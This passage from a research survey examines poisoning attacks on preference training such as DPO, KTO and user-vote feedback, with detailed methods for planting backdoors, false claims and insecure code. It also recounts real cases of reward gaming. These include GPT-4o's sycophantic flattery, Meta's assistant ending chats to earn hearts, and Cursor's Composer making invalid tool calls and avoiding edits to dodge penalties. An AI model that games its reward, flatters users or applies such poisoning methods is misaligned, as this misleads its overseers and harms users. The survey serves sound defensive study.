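That tradeoff is a poor one when the attack is small. In other tests on SHP and two more datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each and a different set of candidate answers, flipping 5% of labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015. Every method with the penalty moved it by at least 0.023. These tests may understate the danger of small attacks, since the 5% attack was the first part of a 30% attack with a distant target. An attacker who could flip only a few labels would probably pick a closer target.

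Yang and colleagues also tried a neural network with eight hidden units. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 with trimming, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both. They did not fine-tune a language model in any of their experiments.

### How many labels an attacker needs

Estimates of how much of the data an attacker must poison range from a fraction of a percent to a quarter. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacker's goal and in what the attacker is allowed to change.

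| Work | What the attacker changes | Goal | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | Raise or lower chosen outcomes in a reward model | 0.3% at best, 1% to 10% in many other tests |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | Make answers longer | 3.5% to 4.6% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels and prompts | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels | Harmful answers in general | About 25% |

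The 0.3% figure comes from an attack on a safety dataset and a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, which succeeded nearly every time. Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. One treats the labels as continuous numbers, optimizes them with gradients, and converts them back to labels. The other flips the comparisons whose answers are most similar to the target. The simpler attack often did as well and sometimes much better, so a capable attacker may not need the gradient method. Existing poisoning defenses barely reduced the attack's success on the safety dataset.

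Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for ways to make existing attacks work with fewer flips. Many sets of flips can produce the same reward model. If the model has 3,000 features and is trained on 160,000 comparisons, the flips affect training only through 3,000 sums, so the attacker can look for a smaller set with the same sums. The method treats each label as a probability, solves a linear program for the smallest change, and rounds the results back to whole labels.

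Kusaka and colleagues applied this to an attack that flips 5% of labels to make answers longer. On HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic, it reduced the number of flips needed by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. On a dataset less than half that size, the reduction was 8% to 13%. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, there was no reduction, because the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

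On HH-RLHF, the original attack made the answers of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, 55% longer. The version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer, about half the effect. The theoretical guarantee of the same result with fewer flips applies only when the features stay fixed and labels can take fractional values, and neither is true when a developer trains a whole language model.

### Whether DPO is easier to poison than RLHF

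Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, compared with at least 4% through PPO. They repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack, which adds a trigger and flips the label, on three 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO on the same data. They took the PPO figure from the earlier work.

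The attacker also chose which records to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then picked the comparisons where it favored the honest winner most strongly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the final answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data, the ratings were:

| Poisoned share | Random records | Chosen records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
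| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

Choosing which records to poison let the attacker get the same result with an eighth of the poison. With random records, DPO needed about as much poison as PPO, so the headline gap between them comes mostly from the choice of records. This reduction also required repeated training. After two passes over the data, the chosen records at 0.5% poison scored 2.09 and the random ones 1.99. The main PPO results came from a single pass.

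DPO may be particularly vulnerable to an attacker who chooses which records to poison, because choosing those with the largest reward gap didn't help against Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning offer some protection. But the attacker needs to know which model the developer is training. The most useful records for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

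An attacker who could only flip labels had to flip about 25% of them to make a model generally harmful, even when choosing which records to target. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this impractical. For this goal, preventing annotators from editing prompts raises the share of data an attacker must poison about fiftyfold. Filtering worked less well. Discarding the 10% of records with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Discarding the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned records the attacker had chosen, but few of those picked at random.

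Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$ makes DPO easier to poison. Under the formula $\beta v$, lowering $\beta$ weakens each flip, but it weakens the pull of the honest records in the same proportion, so the attacker's relative influence stays the same. A low $\beta$ also lets the model move further from the reference.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical comparison, concludes that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the attacker's target moves away from the reference model. Its attacker adds invented comparisons instead of flipping existing ones, and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. The experiments suggest the opposite, but the results don't contradict each other, because the attacker in this paper has no trigger and wants to control the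 whole policy.

Their lower bound for DPO is also weak when there is plenty of honest data. Leaving out the rounding, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2-\bar n$$

invented pairs, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization, $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker will accept, and $\bar n$ is the number of honest pairs. In the 30% experiment on SHP, the target was about 20 units from the reference. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the first part of the formula comes to at most about 1,440. Subtracting 160,000 honest pairs makes the result negative, so the bound has no force. Nika and colleagues note that it is meaningful only for distant targets or small datasets.

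This theory doesn't establish that an attacker must add more pairs when the original dataset is larger. The formulas that grow with the dataset are upper bounds, which give a number of pairs that is enough for an attack, and the lower bound shrinks as honest data accumulates. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite the theory as showing that an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

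## One ordinary user with a vote button

A chatbot user has less access than an annotator. They can type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the chatbot writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such user could plant a false claim that the model would repeat to everyone else. The attack assumes that the company periodically retrains its model on users' votes.

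People have considered training on user votes safe for three reasons. One user's votes are a tiny part of the total, preference training supposedly changes a model's tone but not the facts it states, and users can't dictate the answers they vote on.

### Learning from single votes

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, whereas reward models and DPO learn from pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works with single votes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. In the form that Hilel and colleagues used, the loss is

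$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The vote $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ is the average change across the model's own answers to the prompt. Training can lower the loss on an upvoted answer only by raising that answer's probability by more than this average. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although a single vote carries less information than a comparison.

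KTO also treats surprising votes differently from DPO. A vote's weight in training is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(f\beta(r-z_0))$. This is 0.25 when $s$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.01 when $s$ is 0.01. DPO would give the corresponding comparisons weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Under KTO, a vote that strongly contradicts what the model has learned therefore has very little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because such votes are often mistakes, though they warn that KTO may also ignore votes that are correct but hard to learn from.

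This gives little protection against a planted claim. The number $r$ measures change since the start of training, so at the start every vote gets the full weight of 0.25, whether the answer is true or false.

The way KTO weights votes could also help an attacker. If thumbs-down votes outnumber thumbs-up votes ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as much weight as each thumbs-down. An attacker who cast only the rarer kind of vote would get that extra weight on every vote. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Hilel and colleagues weighted both kinds equally.

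### An answer that is likely but not certain

One of the false claims in the experiments is about a made-up animal, the "wag", that supposedly lives in the African jungle. A model asked simply what a wag is will almost never describe such an animal, so the attacker has nothing to upvote. The attacker could tell the model to repeat the false claim, but then the claim is practically certain to appear, and a thumbs-up can't make it any more likely.

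The attacker in Hilel and colleagues' study has the model choose at random between the false sentence and a true one, for example that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker then upvotes the false sentence or downvotes the true one, depending on which appears.

A simplified calculation shows why an even chance works best. Suppose the model can give only these two sentences and picks the false one with probability $p$. An upvote for the false sentence shifts the odds in its favor by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and the attacker gets the chance to cast that vote in a share $p$ of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

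$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. To collect 200 upvotes for the false sentence, the attacker needs about 400 attempts when $p$ is one half and 20,000 when $p$ is 1%. Also downvoting the honest sentence doubles the push, because the attacker can then use every attempt.

The attacker wants the false claim to appear when other people ask ordinary questions about wags. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters to answer the attacker's prompt and the ordinary questions, so a change that makes the claim more likely after one prompt also makes it more likely after similar ones. A stronger version of the attack adds an ordinary question to the attacker's prompt to make the prompts more similar.

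### What 200 poisoned votes did

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 votes, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and stood in for honest users' votes. To test the model, they paired false statements about the invented animal with honest ones and counted how often the model gave the false one the higher probability.

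| What the attacker controls | False statement preferred |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Prompts and votes | 51% |
| Prompts and votes, with the plain question added | 65% |
| Prompts, votes and the answers themselves | 97% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only this test would not have noticed the attack. At one vote a minute, 200 votes take a little over three hours. They would also have fit within OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user ID for InstructGPT.

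Choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the 51% result means that the model had lost its strong preference for the honest statement. It leaned toward the false one only at 65%. Hilel and colleagues' published configuration also uses the same list of false statements for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the model recognizing sentences it was trained on.

The training also used a high learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was 20 times the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. A developer who used a lower rate might see a smaller effect.

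A script built the dataset from prepared sentences and assigned every vote by rule, so the experiments don't show how often a commercial chatbot would agree to choose at random or how evenly it would choose. Hilel and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may already filter out such feedback.

They then tried false headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 stock index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. Poisoning raised the share of questions on which the model preferred the fake news from 34% to 80.7%. The starting share was high because the model was weak.

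The last target was insecure code. The attacker upvoted programs that contact a cryptocurrency exchange without checking its security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. In the 2025 version of the work, 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000 raised the model's preference for such code from at most 3% to 53%. The 2026 revision added a test of programs the model wrote freely, and 60% contained the flaw.

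### Open-ended answers

The attack was much less effective at planting false facts when the model had to write its own answers. Hilel and colleagues removed the answer options, asked plain questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply repeated the planted claim or showed its influence. With the usual number of poisoned examples, the invented facts and fake news mostly did not appear. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded only 16% of the time. Casting that many votes at one a minute would take a person 83 hours.

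A model can fail the multiple-choice test and still be almost harmless in conversation. Suppose it describes a wag as a jungle animal in one answer out of 1,000, as a dog-walking app in one out of 2,000, and otherwise says it doesn't know the word. It fails the test because it gives the false description twice as often as the true one, but 999 users out of 1,000 will never see the false description.

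The two tests also used differently trained models. For the open-ended test, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes over the data instead of one, because the original settings risked making the model collapse. This change may explain some of the gap between the tests. The need for it also suggests that a model's multiple-choice scores, including the one for general knowledge, could look normal while its free writing was collapsing.

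Insecure code probably spread better because it requires a much smaller change. A model asked for a program will write one anyway, and the insecure version differs from the safe one by a single setting. The poisoned prompts also contained an ordinary request for code, similar to what a real user would type. For software companies, this is the most worrying result in the work, though it covers only one flaw in one 7-billion-parameter model.

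The attack had only small effects with DPO. The model preferred the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* concludes in its abstract that the vulnerability isn't specific to one loss, but the 11% result is too weak to support this, since the invented animal started at 5%. The result doesn't show that DPO is safe either, because Hilel and colleagues kept the settings as close as possible to those for KTO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the best settings for one method don't necessarily suit the other.

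New statements may be particularly hard to plant through DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also found that a preference learned through DPO carried over poorly to new answers, and suggests that this happens because DPO trains on the gap between two answers. Training can widen that gap by making the honest answer less likely or by making the false one more likely, but only the second makes users more likely to see the false claim.

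### Poisoned prompts without votes

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who can't vote but whose prompts end up in the training data, with a reward model scoring the answers. The attacker can either search for prompts that lead to toxic answers the reward model mistakenly scores highly, or optimize a prefix that steers the model toward such answers. Training then reinforces the toxic answers, even though no one has submitted a dishonest label. Neither attack requires access to the target model's internals.

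When crafted prompts made up 1% of the data, answers to prompts containing a chosen trigger word scored up to twice as high for toxicity. Those answers could still be mild if the original score was low. Chen and colleagues conclude that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever developers train on users' prompts, which is a lot to infer from, at most, a doubling. The open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis* are a good reason for caution, since a measurable shift in a model may change few of the answers people read.

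### Rate or count

A large company collects millions of votes, so 200 poisoned ones would be a tiny share. That protects the company only if an attack must poison a certain fraction of the votes rather than a certain number.

Using the fake headlines, Hilel and colleagues varied both and trained 240 models for each combination. In the 2025 results, 1,000 poisoned votes raised the preference for fake news from 26.75% to 85% when there were 2,000 ordinary votes, and from 32% to 73% when there were 10,000. The extra ordinary votes cut the poisoning rate from 33% to 9%, but the attack's gain fell only from 58 percentage points to 41.

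The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

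Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The number of poisoned examples also determined the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In another of their experiments, further training on clean data alone weakened a backdoor, so the order in which a model sees the data can matter.

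Rando and Tramèr had come to the opposite conclusion two years earlier, because two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%. (Javier Rando is an author of both papers.)

Their test can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned examples. The dataset always had the same size, so a lower rate also meant fewer poisoned comparisons, and the second pass added no new ones. The result is therefore also what we would expect if only the number of distinct poisoned examples mattered. Telling the two explanations apart requires keeping the poisoned data fixed while varying the amount of honest data. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining had not done this.

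| Work | Training | Poison | Honest data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens of text | Similar effect at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Various fixed counts | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Count decides, size matters little |
| Hilel and colleagues | KTO | 1,000 votes | 2,000 or 10,000 votes on other subjects | Gain falls from 58 to 41 points |
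| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO | 3% or 5% | The rest of 42,500 comparisons about harmful requests | 5% works better, even with fewer passes |

The case for the count is strong for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, it rests mostly on Hilel and colleagues, and the honest votes in their experiment did unusually little to counteract the poisoned ones. Those votes came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr-7B had already trained on, so they expected the votes to change its behavior very little. Votes from real users would be new to the model and might counteract the poisoned ones more.

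The subject of the honest votes probably matters as much as their number. Suppose a Bradley-Terry ranking has 250 fake votes for A over B and 250 honest votes for B over A. The model gives A a 50% chance of beating B. Adding 25,000 honest votes for B over A cuts that chance to 1%. Adding 25,000 honest votes between C and D instead, with neither ever compared to A or B, leaves it at 50%. Both cases have 250 fake votes and a 1% poisoning rate, but the attack succeeds only in the second.

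The clean data in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues were closer to the votes between C and D. Each training set had equal numbers of plain refusals and poisoned examples, and all the extra data came from harmless instructions on other topics. By contrast, nearly all of Rando and Tramèr's honest comparisons trained the model to avoid harmful answers. An attacker who picks an obscure subject such as the wag faces no opposition, because no honest user has voted on it. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved for a simple case that KTO with equal weights favors the majority's answer when votes conflict, but that requires a majority to have voted.

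Closely related clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts.

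Their explanation is that the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could account for the German. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so adding them teaches the model to connect German with Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss the danger.

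This wouldn't help the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who wants the claim to reach everyone and uses no trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the poisoned lists, adding clean data no longer had any effect. Their results also support a minimum count. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, one model answered in a 19th-century manner 77.3% of the time when trained on 600 poisoned examples among some 20,000 clean ones, compared with 7.7% for 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size.

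The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned. More complicated behavior may also require more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a trigger meant to make an AI agent take an action, not just produce a kind of text. With 0.01% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though that share of poisoned data was more than 60 times what was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish.

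## Feedback loops that went wrong without an attacker

Hilel and colleagues had to assume that a company retrains its model on users' reactions. OpenAI, Meta and the code-editor company Cursor have all done this, and each has described how honest feedback taught its model unwanted behavior.

### ChatGPT learns to flatter

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions.

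OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT is trained on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The votes probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

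A signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. In a made-up example, the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads after any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to favor it. OpenAI reports a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

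OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't disclose the weight of the new signal or the number of votes behind it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a blunter explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

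The update had passed most of its tests. It did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. People also liked it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. But OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs-up votes, which the update had trained the model to earn, so a high thumbs-up score couldn't reveal that people were approving of flattery.

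None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The only warning came from people who tried the model by hand. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because the A/B results were good.

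Users complained at once. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, but chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss this kind of gradual drift.

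OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, gave more weight to manual testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. How much this helps depends on how satisfaction is measured, since HH had also done well at getting people to come back every day.

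### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the votes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at Meta. The researchers trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight they gave to a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

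| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Training on hearts therefore taught the assistant to say goodbye as well as to be pleasant. At the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason and then said goodbye again in every turn.

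Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, which would give a dishonest user some leverage. A person who gave a heart to every answer would produce as many as ordinary users do across a thousand times as many messages. Meta also raised the share of examples with a heart to 10% in its training data. About 100,000 other hearts in the training set would still dilute an attacker's.

Han and colleagues knew that some of the feedback was adversarial. Removing examples that taught the reward model to penalize proper refusals helped only a little, so they kept the adversarial examples, did no major filtering, and relied on the separate safety reward. That reward can discourage unsafe answers, but there is no reason it would penalize a favorable mention of a brand. OpenAI and Cursor don't mention filtering out hostile feedback in their accounts.

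### A new coding model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests for significant regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

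The speed matters because training works best on data that the current version produced, and older data raises the risk of pushing a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor had already used the approach for its autocomplete feature, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the prompts and editor actions of anyone who turns off Privacy Mode, which an attacker could also do.

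In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, and the faster responses may account for some of the increase in satisfaction. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5.

The training also went wrong twice. Composer works by calling tools, such as those that read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

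Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this sort of cheating easier to catch, because each attempt works as a bug report. That is reasonable when the cheating annoys people, but a user who didn't notice a flaw, such as the insecure code in Hilel and colleagues' experiments, would keep the edit and not complain. The change would then look like a success on both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction.

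With a five-hour cycle, an attacker would also learn quickly whether an attempt had worked. But each later cycle adds new feedback from honest users, which might undo the damage.

### Feedback meant for one group

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work, which would give each person more influence over the model. If 50 developers at a company contribute equally, each supplies 2% of the feedback, far more than anyone could supply to a model that all customers share. Any damage from bad feedback would stay inside the company only if the specialized part were separate from the shared weights.

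OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preference that spread beyond the setting where it was trained. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage the style of one called "Nerdy". The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins, though no users had voted for them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

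OpenAI applied the reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples then reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. The words were harmless, but a commercial or political slant could plausibly spread the same way.

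Keeping all learning on one person's device prevents that kind of spread, but it doesn't make the feedback reliable. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small assistants that trained every night on the day's apparent successes. In one set of shopping experiments, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction and mistook polite thanks for approval. Three of the five assistants collapsed after training on such mistakes on the first night. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five assistants stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks. Their performance then declined because the judge accepted too few examples.

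In simulated customer service, the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done the job, so 80% of the training examples were failures that a customer had thanked the assistant for. The users were simulated and the models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, but customers of a real service often can't see the outcome either.

### Honest judges and skewed answers

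Preference data can mislead even when every judgment is sound, because the model in training usually writes the answers that people compare. To demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that about half its answers to prompts containing "can you" were good and mentioned AI, while the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

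In 41.21% of the pairs, only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the loser did. GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content, so it wasn't biased toward the word. But a comparison records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality. PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%, so even answers to prompts without the trigger phrase mentioned it.

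A clean reward model doesn't prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, and all four scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. Using these models to pick the best of several answers still increased the mentions, because the answers that contained the word were better. The trusted reward data that Baumgärtner and colleagues recommended would therefore fail against an advertiser who gets a model to write its best answers whenever it mentions the product.

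The effect was much weaker in models that didn't already link the word with quality. PPO with a reward model trained on the skewed comparisons raised mentions from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. But when Hahm and colleagues mixed such pairs into Anthropic's ordinary comparisons to train a reward model, a 5% share was enough to amplify the bias about as much as the original dataset had.

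Existing remedies also sacrifice quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited mentions to 59% and 67%, but the resulting assistants beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. A third method won more than 90% of comparisons, but mentions reached 100%.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever links quality and bias in this way. Meta's goodbyes are a natural example of something close to this, since an irrelevant habit happened to accompany what users liked.

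### Deliberate campaigns

The flattery and the goodbyes came from many honest users who tended to react the same way. A small hostile group would have to outweigh those users or find a subject they don't vote on, and none of the three companies has published a test of either. There is some evidence that a minority can affect how a model treats people like them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) trained models on simulated thumbs-up votes and found that the models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

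People have attacked feedback buttons on other systems. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He didn't say whether any attempt changed the filter. Spammers had an advantage over chatbot users because they could write the messages as well as label them.

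There appears to be no public record of a confirmed campaign of this kind against a chat model's feedback buttons. So far, organized groups have targeted the web text that AI companies collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that supplies website owners with corrupted data for AI crawlers. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that is devoted to data poisoning. If each follower gave one heart to a chatbot's answer, the total would be almost half of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set, though Meta may have drawn those from a much larger pool.

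## Personalized reward models: who is moved by a poisoned minority

A handful of hostile accounts can do little to a reward model that learns from millions of people, unless they pick a subject on which nobody else votes. Personalization gives them another way to influence the model. If a system learns separately from each group of users with similar tastes, 20 fake users can make up a large share of one group even if they are a negligible share of all users.

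Nobody appears to have poisoned the training data of a personalized reward model and measured which users it harms. The nearest evidence comes from studies of random errors in users' answers and of attacks on ordinary classifiers, and from theory about simpler personalized models.

### Where each design keeps a user's taste

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave each user a vector $z$. The user compares a few pairs of answers, an encoder network turns those choices into $z$, and a reward model uses $z$ to compute a score $r(x,y,z)$. All users share the encoder and the reward model, so the developer can add a new user without retraining either.

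Poddar and colleagues tested this method, known as VPL, on simulated users. In one dataset, one user cared only about helpfulness and the other only about honesty. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. A GPT-2 reward model without personalization predicted 49.8% of the remaining choices correctly, no better than guessing, while VPL predicted 74.8% correctly.

LoRe, the 2025 method behind *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), also gives each user a short vector. Its entries are weights on a few shared scoring functions, and the system fits these weights to the user's comparisons instead of running the comparisons through an encoder. Other designs put a user's past comparisons, or a written summary of them, into the model's input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests some of these designs alongside VPL.

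A mixture model describes each user as a blend of a few typical users. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, started from an old idea in psychology, that each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Their system learns $K$ typical ideal points $\mathbf{p}_k$, called prototypes, and places user $i$ at

$$\mathbf{a}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\mathbf{p}_k,\qquad w_{i,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_{i,k}=1$$

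For a new user with some comparisons, the system fits only the weights. For a new user with none, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of all the users seen so far, which would include any fake users.

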